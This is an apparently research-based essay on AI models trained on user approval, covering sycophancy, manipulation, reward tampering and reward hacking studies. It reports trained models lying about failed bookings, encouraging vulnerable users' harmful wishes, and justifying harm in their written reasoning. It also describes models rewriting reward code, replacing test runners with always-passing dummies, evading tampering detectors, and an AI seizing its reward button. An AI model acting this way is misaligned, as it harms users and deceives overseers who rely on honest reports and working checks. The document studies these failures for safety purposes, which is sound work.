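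This kind of penalty requires a way to tell when the user is wrong. Otherwise, it would also punish the assistant for agreeing with users who are right. Developers who could reliably identify false views could often reward correct answers directly, so the penalty is most useful when they can recognise a mistake but can't easily score the other qualities of a good answer.

It also needs a reliable detector of agreement, which Shapira and colleagues regard as the main practical difficulty. Users often imply their views without stating them, and an answer can endorse a view through its emphasis. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. For example, the assistant could tell the manager, "Old servers do often damage files." The sentence is true and doesn't mention the 40 files, so a detector might well classify it as neutral. The manager would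 probably still take it as a yes.

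## Will the agent manipulate the user?

A sycophantic assistant gives the manager the agreement they already want, while a manipulative one changes what the manager believes or wants, for example by talking them out of caring about the 40 corrupted files.

Exploiting a user's bias and changing what the user does can overlap, because agreement can strengthen a user's view, as it did in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. One way to separate them is to ask what the user would have done without the agent. An agent exploits a bias if it endorses a plan the user had already settled on, but it changes what the user does if it tips an undecided user towards the plan. Williams and colleagues call both "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as a change in someone's values.

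Researchers can identify some of these incentives from causal diagrams, but they need experiments to find out whether training teaches a model to act on them.

### Training on simulated ratings

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained language model. In each round, the model talked to thousands of simulated users, and another language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model towards the thumbs-up conversations and away from the thumbs-down ones, then repeated the process with the updated model until ratings stopped rising. Their training method, a version of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, learns from single ratings, so it doesn't need the paired comparisons used in ordinary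 RLHF.

They did this in four settings, at first assuming that every user could be won over by harmful replies.

| Setting | What earns a good rating | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Almost always gave suitable advice | Encouraged the wish, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | No mention of a failed booking | Usually admitted the error | Hid the error in one of three ways |
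| Risky acts | The good experience that follows the act | Sometimes gave poor advice | Left out the risks, so more users went ahead |
| Politics | Agreement with the user's politics | Often agreed | Agreed even with extreme views |

Williams and colleagues chart the rates of harmful conversations before and after training without listing the numbers, and in their summary they call the rise dramatic. It took only a few rounds of training. That speed surprised them because the best-rated replies were often ones that safety training had discouraged, and the model could find them only through random variation in its own answers.

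In the therapy and politics settings, the model mostly served wishes and opinions that users already had, but in the setting about risky acts, the users were undecided. One, an organ transplant patient, wondered whether to skip a day's dose of the drug that prevents rejection. The trained model replied that missing one dose wouldn't make much difference. The patient skipped it and reported feeling wonderful. In this setting, users who enjoy the act tend to rate the rest of the conversation highly. The model therefore gained approval by changing what the user did, long before any harm could affect a rating.

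### When the booking fails

The booking assistant has a tool for reserving tickets, tables, rooms and flights, but the tool always returns an error that the user can't see. In terms of the fix, disclose or hide model, a repair is impossible and q is zero, because the user rates the assistant before finding out. Simulated users also tended to give poor ratings when they heard about an error, so a was low. All of this favours hiding the failure, and Williams and colleagues found that the model learned three ways to do it:

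- It claimed that the booking had succeeded.
- It cast doubt on whether the user should book at all.
- It carried on as if it had never tried, for example by asking for more details.

In one conversation, a user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival but wondered whether reading so many subtitles would be tiring. The original model mentioned a technical problem and offered to try again. After training, the model said it had found the information and invented dates and a price of $50. A version trained with a filter against harmful replies agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested starting with a shorter film or a trailer.

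In some conversations, the error messages also included an instruction not to give false information. The assistant still gave false information, for example by confirming a table for two at a restaurant whose reservation system was down. A model trained only on the setting about risky acts also lied consistently about bookings, so the behaviour carried over to a task it had not been trained on.

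The three tactics differ in how easily the user can discover them. The couple will discover a false confirmation when they arrive at the restaurant. But someone who decides against going to the festival has nothing to check, and may remember the advice as thoughtful.

This difference matters for anyone trying to make an agent honest by catching its lies. Suppose that a false confirmation earns 10 if the user believes it and −10 if the user discovers the lie before rating. Talking the user out of booking sometimes fails and earns 7 on average, while admitting the error earns 4. If users never discover lies in time, the agent lies. If they discover them 20% of the time, lying earns only 6 on average, so the agent talks them out of booking instead, and admitting the error is still the worst option. Better lie detection has made the agent more manipulative, and it will make the agent honest only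 if users or developers can also recognise the manipulation.

### Two users in a hundred

Most people who tell a therapist about an addiction probably don't want encouragement to continue. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into a vulnerable group, who rewarded encouragement, and a larger group, who rewarded good advice. The model could see notes that described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

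Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while treating the others appropriately. In one example, a restaurant owner called Mateo had shouted at his staff and his wife and wanted to stop. The trained model helped an independent version of Mateo look for the causes of his anger, but told a gullible version that his staff and family were weak and that he should yell at them more often.

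Suppose good advice earns a rating of 8 from most users but 3 from vulnerable ones, while encouragement earns 2 from most users and 9 from vulnerable ones. Training then favours giving encouragement only to the vulnerable users, and average satisfaction doesn't reveal this targeting.

| What the model does | Average rating if 2% of users are vulnerable |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 7.90 |
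| Encourages everyone | 2.14 |
| Encourages only vulnerable users | 8.02 |

Targeting earns the highest average, but only by 0.12. A company that tracked average satisfaction would see a slight improvement, and 98% of its users would have no reason to complain.

The model also has to recognise vulnerable users. With these ratings, encouragement gains 6 from a vulnerable user and loses 6 from anyone else, so it raises the expected rating only if the user is more likely than not to be vulnerable. Suppose that 18 of the 20 vulnerable users in every 1,000 share some trait. If 10 of the other 980 also have it, a user with the trait has a 64% chance of being vulnerable, and the model encourages them. If 50 of the others have it, the probability falls to 26%, and the model gives good advice. Small vulnerable groups are therefore safer when they are hard to tell apart from everyone else.

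Williams and colleagues ran follow-up experiments in which half the users were vulnerable, and they varied the clues about which users these were. The model learned to target vulnerable users even when the only clue was whether they liked red or blue, and it learned this faster than when the notes described users as gullible. In the hardest cases, the two groups' opening messages differed only subtly or not at all, so the model had to rely largely on the user's next message. In those cases, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others. An agent that guesses wrong can therefore also harm people outside the group it targets.

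These vulnerable users reliably gave good ratings for support and for nothing else. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn who rewards encouragement, which is different from learning who is easy to persuade.

Williams and colleagues argue that the number of conversations with vulnerable users probably matters more than their share. A model can learn to talk about Paris even if less than 5% of its training data is about Paris. If this is right, a large service is at greater risk than a small one. Even 2% of the 100,000 hearts that Han and colleagues used would be 2,000 examples.

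Paid annotators are harder to target than users. The model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators have in common. It has much more information about a user, from the user's messages and any notes the chatbot keeps between conversations.

### Why standard tests miss it

Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through three published tests, two of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Higher scores are worse on all three. The first sycophancy test measures how a user's hints affect the model's accuracy on quiz questions, and the second measures how a user's attitude to a piece of work affects the model's feedback on it.

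| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users vulnerable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% vulnerable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Risky acts | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The model that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the original, and the booking model scored the same as the original. The tests contain no users who look vulnerable, so they don't trigger the behaviour. In a discussion of the work, the researchers guessed that adding the vulnerable users' traits to the test prompts would produce much worse scores. But testers would have to know which traits to add, and few would think to include one such as a fondness for red.

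A monitor that looked for admissions of manipulation in a model's written reasoning would find few. Williams and colleagues asked a therapy model, trained with users of whom 10% were vulnerable, to write down its reasons before replying. It occasionally admitted that it was exploiting a user, but it nearly always justified harmful advice as being good for them. Despite a note that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user, it recommended the drug, reasoning that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". They call this motivated reasoning, after the human habit of finding arguments for what one already wants to do. They also caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answers.

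### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix examples of harmless behaviour from two public datasets into each round of training. This reduced harm slightly in some settings but did little overall, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. In therapy talk it left the harmful behaviour largely intact but improved the test scores, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the model safer than before. Sycophancy in answers fell to 0.06 and toxicity to 0.04, both well below the original model's scores.

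The second remedy was to use GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to check each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried general instructions, a written list of principles, a five-point scale of harm and a version that used rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but it failed for different reasons in different settings, and no version was clearly the best.

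In the therapy and politics conversations, the filter recognised most of the harmful ones, and by the end of training it was rejecting nearly all the therapy conversations, yet the model still became harmful. The researchers think this happened because, among the conversations that passed the filter, slightly irresponsible replies earned better ratings than responsible ones, and the model learned to go further in the same direction. Removing every harmful example may therefore not be enough if ratings favour the worse of two acceptable replies. A filter that checked replies before users saw them would work better here, since it could block harmful ones whatever the model had learned.

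In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from learning to falsely claim that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter had access to the failed tool call and was instructed to treat hiding errors from the user as deception. It still let the discouraging replies through, perhaps because each one reads like sensible advice. This result matches the earlier example, in which catching more lies makes persuasion the agent's best option. The filter also often failed to recognise harmful advice in the setting about risky acts.

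### Would real users produce the same result?

No real person rated any of these conversations. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, including a booking tool that always fails and harmful acts that consistently lead to good experiences. In most settings, the simulated user was a copy of the model they were training, which may have made it unusually easy to please.

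They reply that the result needs only a small minority of users to reward harmful behaviour. This is a good answer to the objection that most people would rate differently, but it doesn't show how often targeting would happen in practice. Targeting would be harder to learn than it was in the simulation, because real ratings are rare and noisy, and real vulnerable people don't always reward encouragement.

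The researchers found similar behaviour in Llama, which has 8 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion, so model size matters less than it might seem. All of these models are small by current standards, though, and a more capable one might be better at resisting bad incentives or at exploiting them. Training over longer conversations might also matter, because a model would have time to manipulate a user gradually. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and produced no significant increase in harm compared with one or two turns.

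Evidence from real services is suggestive. The farewells that Meta's chatbot learned are a much milder fault than encouraging drug use, but after OpenAI's sycophantic update, GPT-4o urged users to act on impulse. Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging people to do serious harm, as of 2024, happened on some of the few platforms known to optimise for user feedback. Such platforms may attract more vulnerable users, so the cases don't show that the training caused the harm. But according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, makers of companion apps, some of which offer therapy, have openly embraced optimising for engagement, so the conditions for targeting exist.

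### Competing for an audience

Many agents will have to compete with others for approval, as advertisers and politicians do. Competition can give an agent a reason to exaggerate that it would otherwise lack. Suppose a reader gives a thumbs-up to any sales pitch they score at 6 or more. An honest pitch that scores 7 gets a thumbs-up, so exaggerating would gain nothing. But if the reader must choose between two pitches, the honest pitch that scores 7 loses to an exaggerated one that scores 8.

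In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated readers chose between two versions of each text, and the models learned from the winning versions. In the variant shown below, the models also learned to predict the readers' comments. GPT-4o then checked the texts for harmful content.

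| Content flagged | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

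Harmful content increased in nine of the ten cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The study's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, amounts to about three more posts in every hundred. Llama's posts became more accurate. When El and Zou described the simulated readers by age, income and similar traits instead of by biography, misrepresentation and populism still rose on average, but election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

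The researchers also asked real people which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained Llama model's description over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. Training on simulated readers can therefore teach a model to appeal to real ones. Most of the gain must have come from something other than lying, such as better writing, because GPT-4o had flagged only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches as misrepresentation.

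The study is weaker evidence about competition itself. It didn't include models trained on ratings of single texts for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of having a rival from the effect of seeking approval. Its simulated readers also had no way to check claims. El and Zou point out that real readers can use outside knowledge and penalise fabrications, and a rival with something to gain might help them do so.

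### Newer models and real people

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether 15 models would exploit a customer's weakness on behalf of a business. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended, then secretly told it to sell the other. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. A model that had always recommended the refund now cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

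Twelve of the models used customers' distress or money worries in this way. Among the nine open models, the hidden goal raised the rate of exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who said money was tight than for those who said it wasn't. The gap grew to 15.8 percentage points when the instructions promised the model 100 points for success and told it to consider what the customer believed, wanted and feared. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-6.1-sol, showed no significant targeting of customers who were distressed or short of money, and GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever promoted the hidden goal.

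The study shows that many models can already recognise a vulnerable user and adapt their arguments, as targeting requires. The two exceptions suggest that developers can train models not to target vulnerable users, at least when a business asks them to do so. Because the models were following instructions, the study doesn't show that training on approval makes them manipulative.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India, with real stakes for participants. According to Jiang and colleagues, the study had 10,101 participants and found that how often a model tries to manipulate people doesn't reliably predict how well it succeeds. The number of manipulative replies, which most of the studies above measure, is therefore a poor guide to the harm those replies cause.

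Users' ratings may be no more reliable. Jiang and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which people took advice from a language model with a hidden objective. The participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, but they still rated the model as helpful.

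## When does tampering with the approval signal pay?

An assistant that can write to the ratings database can record a thumbs-up whatever the manager thinks. This is reward tampering, and it bypasses the user's judgement. An assistant that instead talks the manager out of caring about the 40 corrupted files still needs the manager to click thumbs-up.

Kumar and colleagues use the word "tampering" more broadly to include manipulating the user, because they treat the user as part of the system that produces feedback.

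### Reading an incentive off a diagram

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies these incentives with causal influence diagrams. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it tries to maximise and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. An agent can gain reward by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to a reward.

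In the server move, at least three paths lead from the assistant's action to recorded approval:

- action → files → manager's judgement → recorded approval
- action → manager's beliefs → manager's judgement → recorded approval
- action → ratings database → recorded approval

The manager wants the assistant to earn approval through the state of the files. Honest reports, concealment and manipulation all affect approval through the manager's beliefs, whereas tampering changes the database directly and bypasses the manager's judgement. If the assistant can affect the database only through the manager's rating, it has no way to tamper and so no incentive to.

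A diagram can rule out an incentive, but a path in it shows only that one is possible. For example, if the database already recorded a thumbs-up for every job, the assistant would gain nothing by altering it.

Everitt and colleagues add that if every path from a piece of information to a reward runs through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that information is to make it more informative. Suppose the assistant makes a list of checksums solely to decide which files to repair. It has a reason to make the list accurate and none to falsify it. If the manager also reads the list before rating the job, the list can affect the rating independently of the repairs, so falsifying it might raise the rating.

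### Changing the score or what it measures

A reward function is the program that turns information into a score. For the server move, it might give 1 for a stored thumbs-up and 0 for a stored thumbs-down. An assistant tampers with the reward function if it rewrites this program to give 1 for everything. It tampers with the function's inputs if it instead replaces a stored thumbs-down with a thumbs-up.

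Everitt and colleagues illustrate both with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants diamonds in a goal area, and no rocks. The recorded reward is

R = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the area).

The user wants Θ_diamond to be 1 and Θ_rock to be −1, but the agent can change either value by stepping on a particular square. An agent that maximises recorded reward sets both to 1 and collects everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the area, it records a reward of 3 for a result worth −1 to the user. In the other version of the problem, the formula stays the same, but the agent covers its camera with pictures of diamonds.

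Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, put language models in similar grids. In one, a tomato garden, an agent can make dry tomatoes look watered. GPT-5-mini's recorded reward averaged 13.26, while its true reward averaged 3.41. This is only weak evidence of deliberate tampering, because the researchers did not tell the models the goal or how it was scored, and an agent that fully exploited the trick could have recorded about 55. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's recorded and true rewards were both 5.01.

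### Judging plans by the current reward function

One remedy, called current-reward-function optimisation, is to have the agent judge its plans by the reward function it has now. An ordinary agent adds up R(S_t; Θ_t), where S_t is the state of the world at time t and Θ_t describes the reward function in force at that time, so it can raise the total by rewriting the function. With the remedy, an agent planning at time k adds up R(S_t; Θ_k) instead. Changing the function to give rocks a value of 1 tomorrow no longer helps, because the agent still uses its current function to value them.

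This creates a problem when the current reward function is wrong. Suppose it rewards collecting rocks by mistake, and the user corrects it whenever the agent passes by. An agent that foresees the correction has a reason to avoid the user, because it would stop collecting rocks once the function was corrected. Everitt and colleagues describe another agent, which plans as if its current function would guide all its later actions. This agent neither avoids the user nor edits the function. But it also has no reason to protect the function from accidents, and it may do things now that make the corrected goal impossible to achieve later.

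The guarantee for this second version requires that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions, a condition that would fail if other people could read the function and respond. It also requires that the reward depend on the state of the world and not on the reward function itself.

The remedy has a more basic gap for an approval-maximiser, because it removes the assistant's reason to rewrite the program that counts thumbs-ups but not its reason to falsify the ratings. If the current function counts the thumbs-ups in the database, a plan to add false ones scores very well by that function.

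Everitt and colleagues suggest dealing with false inputs by basing reward on the agent's own beliefs about the world. The assistant would be rewarded when it believed the files were intact, so a false rating would gain it nothing. But the reward function would have to decode those beliefs correctly, or the agent might gain by entering a state the function decoded wrongly. They also analyse agents that are uncertain about the true reward and that treat feedback as evidence of it.

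### How long tampering takes to pay

Suppose the assistant loses 60 units of approval by breaking into the ratings database, perhaps because it neglects other work. Afterwards it gets 10 units for every job, whereas it would get 5 for honest work. Over n jobs, it gets 10n − 60 units if it tampers and 5n if it works honestly. The two totals are equal at 12 jobs, and tampering gives more approval over any longer period. An assistant that looks only one job ahead compares −50 with 5, so it never tampers.

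Caring about the future made the assistant more honest in the earlier example of a manager who remembers lies, but here it can lead the assistant to tamper. If the assistant gives each job δ times the weight of the one before, it does better by tampering when 5/(1 − δ) is greater than 60, or when δ is above about 0.92. At 0.9 the assistant is honest in both examples. At 0.95 it would still tell the manager about the 40 files if it had to rely on the manager's approval, but it would rather take over the database.

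The risk of being caught changes the sums. Suppose developers discover the break-in immediately with probability q, and the assistant then gets no more approval. Tampering pays if 10n(1 − q) − 60 is greater than 5n, or

q < 1/2 − 6/n.

With 24 jobs remaining, a 25% chance of discovery is enough to deter the assistant from tampering. With 100 remaining, the chance must be at least 44%. A 50% chance is enough however many jobs remain.

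Now suppose developers check repeatedly, with a 2% chance of discovering the tampering before each job's rating. If the assistant must decide at the start, tampering is worthwhile only when it has between 19 and 51 jobs left, because with fewer it cannot recover the 60 units and with more it risks too much of the approval it could earn honestly. If it can choose when to tamper, an assistant with 100 jobs left does best to work honestly for 66 and tamper before the last 34, so a clean record over the first 66 would be poor evidence about the rest.

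Checks can also be expensive. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a trading firm and alters the program that calculates the firm's profit. The owners could expose the error by selling the firm's assets, but many of these are hard to sell, and frequent sales would lose money. So they might check so rarely that the AI could benefit from tampering for a long time.

### Rating one action while taking another

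Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) propose a different way to remove the incentive in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, *a*, and asks the user to rate the other, *k*. Training then makes *k* more or less likely according to the rating. If *a* corrupts the ratings, the inflated rating reinforces *k*, which is no more likely than usual to be an act of tampering.

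Let δ(k) be the user's opinion of k, and let c(a) be the amount that a adds to the recorded rating by tampering. The agent receives δ(k) + c(a). A common training method, policy gradients, changes the policy in proportion to this rating multiplied by ∇log π(k), the direction that makes k more likely. Tampering contributes the following amount to the average change:

E[∇log π(k) · c(a)] = E[∇log π(k)] · E[c(a)] = 0.

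The first equality holds because a and k are independent. The second holds because E[∇log π(k)] is the sum of π(k)∇log π(k) over all actions, which equals the sum of ∇π(k). Probabilities add up to 1, so these gradients add up to zero. This leaves E[∇log π(k) · δ(k)], the change the agent would have received if nobody could tamper. In ordinary training k and a are the same action, so the expectation doesn't factor and c(a) stays in.

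Suppose the user rates honest work at 5 and tampering at 0, but tampering adds 10 to the recorded rating. Suppose also that the agent is equally likely to choose either.

| Training | Average recorded rating of honest work | Average recorded rating of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | 10 |
| Decoupled | 10 | 5 |

Under decoupled approval, the agent still tampers half the time at first. This raises both ratings by an average of 5, so the average rating for honest work remains higher and training makes tampering rarer. This works even if the user doesn't detect the tampering.

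The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the rating, whatever the user is rating. Overwriting every rating with a thumbs-up breaks this assumption but does limited harm if the effect lasts only one step. The overwritten ratings favour no action on average, so they only slow the learning. If the overwriting is permanent, the agent stops learning. The dangerous case is what Uesato and colleagues call a self-aggrandizing action, which raises the ratings of proposals to do that same action. For example, an assistant could install a script that gives a thumbs-up to any proposal to install the script.

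The method also assumes that the user can judge an action's long-run effects, since the agent considers only the next rating. This is harder than rating finished work, because the user has to rate the proposed action without seeing its results. A manager asked to rate "copy the files with the faster tool" must know that the faster tool sometimes corrupts files.

### Apples and movable blocks

Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in REALab, a simulated 3D world in which the distance between two blocks stores the agent's feedback. An agent can change the feedback it reads by pushing or throwing the blocks. Its task was to gather small apples worth 1 each, then unlock a door and take a large apple worth 10. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent read ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

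They tried approval with policy gradients and with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and favours the highest.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
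| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate was presumably accidental. Decoupled approval with policy gradients reduced tampering to the same level.

Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from looking only one step ahead, as all the approval agents did. Without decoupling, these agents moved a block when gathering apples took them beside one, but they did not go looking for blocks, just as the assistant that looks one job ahead would not pay 60 to break into the database. This protection depends on what counts as one step. Uesato and colleagues point out that a single high-level action could set off a long series of smaller ones that ends in tampering. "Reorganise the ratings system" might be such an action.

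The detector's failure matters for any plan that relies on catching the agent. The detector caught all of a separate agent's tampering, but the agent that trained against it learned to shift each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. The earlier calculations treated q as fixed, but training can teach an agent to lower it.

The experiment shows that the method can work when approval is accurate, but not that people can give accurate approval. The ratings came from a neural network that had learned the task with access to the true rewards. It could therefore judge actions the agent never took, which a human user would find hardest.

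### The reward button

In an online essay, *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes imagines a much more capable agent. Developers connect its reward to a physical button, let it experience a few presses and show it a video of the person pressing the button. Byrnes expects a "brain-like" AI, one that learns and plans somewhat as people do, to end up wanting the button pressed, much as a person can become addicted to a drug.

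An owner could get useful work from an AI that wants its approval button pressed, as long as the AI can neither take the button nor manipulate the owner. In one example, the owner gives the AI $100,000 and promises to press the button if it turns this into $1 billion. After withdrawing the money, the owner waits a year before pressing, while lawyers and accountants look for wrongdoing. The AI doesn't care about the owner's interests, but under these conditions its best way to get a press is to make the money legally.

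The AI works because it wants the button pressed. Once it can take the button, the same desire gives it a reason to do so, and to stop anyone from taking it back. Byrnes thinks that a sufficiently powerful AI would want to wipe out most or all of humanity for this reason, and calls motivating an AI with such a button a terrible plan. The AI's earlier good behaviour shows only that work was then the best way to get the button pressed.

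Byrnes quotes a proposal from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) for making the first stage last longer. Developers would reward the AI with secret codes, which they could destroy if it tried to seize them. The first code would provide 99% of all the satisfaction the AI could ever have, and each later code 99% of what remained. Suppose the AI has less than a 1% risk of losing the next code if it cooperates, at least a 2% risk if it rebels, and gets nothing if it loses the code. Cooperation is then worth more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 of the maximum, and rebellion at most 0.98.

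The margin is tiny, and Bostrom notes that the AI may not trust people to give it the reward. If it thought there was a 3% chance that they would withhold the reward even after good work, cooperation would be worth at most 0.97, and a rebellion with a 2% risk would be worth at least 0.9702. Byrnes adds that nobody knows how to give an AI desires this precise, and considers the codes only slightly better than a button.

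The prediction that the AI would want the button pressed is also open to doubt. A commenter on the essay points out that addicts often want to stop wanting the drug, so a clever AI might try to remove its desire for the button press or come to want something only loosely related to the button. Byrnes replies that addicts have other desires that compete with the drug, and that developers following this plan would first remove the AI's other drives. This answers the comparison with addicts better than the concern that the AI's desire might shift to something else, and Byrnes agrees that it is hard to predict what the AI would do with the button once it had power.

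### Language models that tamper

In an early experiment with language models, Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, from echoing a user's politics to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access to a copy of the code that calculated its reward, which they had not trained it to change.

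The model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and hid the tampering in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials. Training the model out of sycophancy made tampering much rarer but did not eliminate it, and adding harmlessness training made no significant difference.

The researchers had told the model that it was in training and given it a private space to plan in. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes that the main uncertainty is whether models would behave this way in natural conditions.

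Later training runs came closer to those conditions. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, on coding tasks with exploitable scoring, without telling them what the exploits were. Some tasks had tests that the models could not overwrite or pass with memorised answers. GPT-OSS-120B sometimes got around these tests by replacing the program that ran them with a dummy that always reported success. This is tampering in the strict sense, although the signal came from automated tests, not a user's approval.

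Opportunities to cheat seem to be common in this kind of training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 collections of training tasks during one run. Some of the faults gave away hidden tests or correct solutions, while others only broke the task and would not have helped a model cheat. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that learned to cheat stopped improving at the real task, or got worse at it, at about the time the cheating began. They also cheated on other coding problems.

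### Does cheating spread to other behaviour?

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on tests can make models untrustworthy in general. They told models about possible cheats and trained them on coding tasks that Anthropic used in real training. According to later summaries of the work, models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to share their developers' aims.

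Attempts to reproduce this have had mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four open models and found that cheating was easy to produce but spread inconsistently. One test put the model in charge of trading at a firm that would expand the model's role if another human manager broke the rules. Among models that had learned about the cheats from documents, the worst result came from Olmo-7B, a small model that misbehaved in 65% of these trials but averaged 12.8% across all the tests. GPT-OSS-120B misbehaved little more than before when it learned about the cheats from its prompt.

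Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect when they trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model's misbehaviour rose as it learned to cheat. When the training prompt said that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", the model still cheated, but its misbehaviour did not rise in this way. How a model interprets cheating may therefore matter as much as the cheating itself. Golechha and colleagues, however, found no measurable benefit from such prompts in their models.

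Jose and Stastny also tried to teach this lesson in advance, with about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a useful way to find faults. The model then spoke well of cheating, but training it to cheat made it behave worse than models that had not seen the documents. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, where higher is worse, its scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents.

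Yudelson and Ivanov found that learning to cheat led to almost no other misbehaviour. Their models also cheated on unfamiliar tasks, but did no worse than before on tests of sabotage, deception and similar behaviour, even when the prompt called cheating a sign of a broken, misaligned model. One possible reason is that these models discovered the cheats for themselves, whereas documents or prompts about cheating might lead a model to associate it with being malicious. Yudelson and Ivanov also acknowledge that their training may have been too weak or too narrow to have a wider effect.

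Their models cheated less persistently than a strict approval-maximiser would. On new tasks, they often stopped after trying one exploit and didn't search for the file that calculated their score, although they used that file when they came across it.

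## Is an agent honest if it treats approval as evidence?

Suppose an agent wants true reward and uses approval only to learn what that is. Misleading the user would make the user's approval less reliable as evidence, so the agent has a reason to be honest that an approval-maximiser lacks.

### Why it would ask an honest question

Researchers study such agents with assistance games, in which a person and an AI assistant share a reward function that only the person knows (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, 2024). These games build on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016. The assistant does well only if the person does, so it has to learn what the person wants from what they say and do. Asking questions is often part of the best strategy, so developers don't need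 to reward it separately.

Suppose the assistant has found the 40 corrupted files but doesn't know whether the manager would want it to restore them from a backup, which delays the launch by a day, or go ahead without them. The two are equally likely. The manager's utility is 10 if the assistant makes the right choice and 0 if it makes the wrong one, minus 1 if the manager has to answer a question.

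An honest question describes the damage and the two options. A rigged one might be "Shall I skip a few leftover files and finish on time?", to which any manager would say yes. With one milder slant, a manager who wants the files restored says so only 60% of the time, while one who wants to go ahead always says so.

| What the assistant does | Chance of the right choice | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
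| Guesses | 50% | 5 |
| Asks honestly | 100% | 9 |
| Asks with a mild slant | 80% | 7 |
| Asks the rigged question | 50% | 4 |

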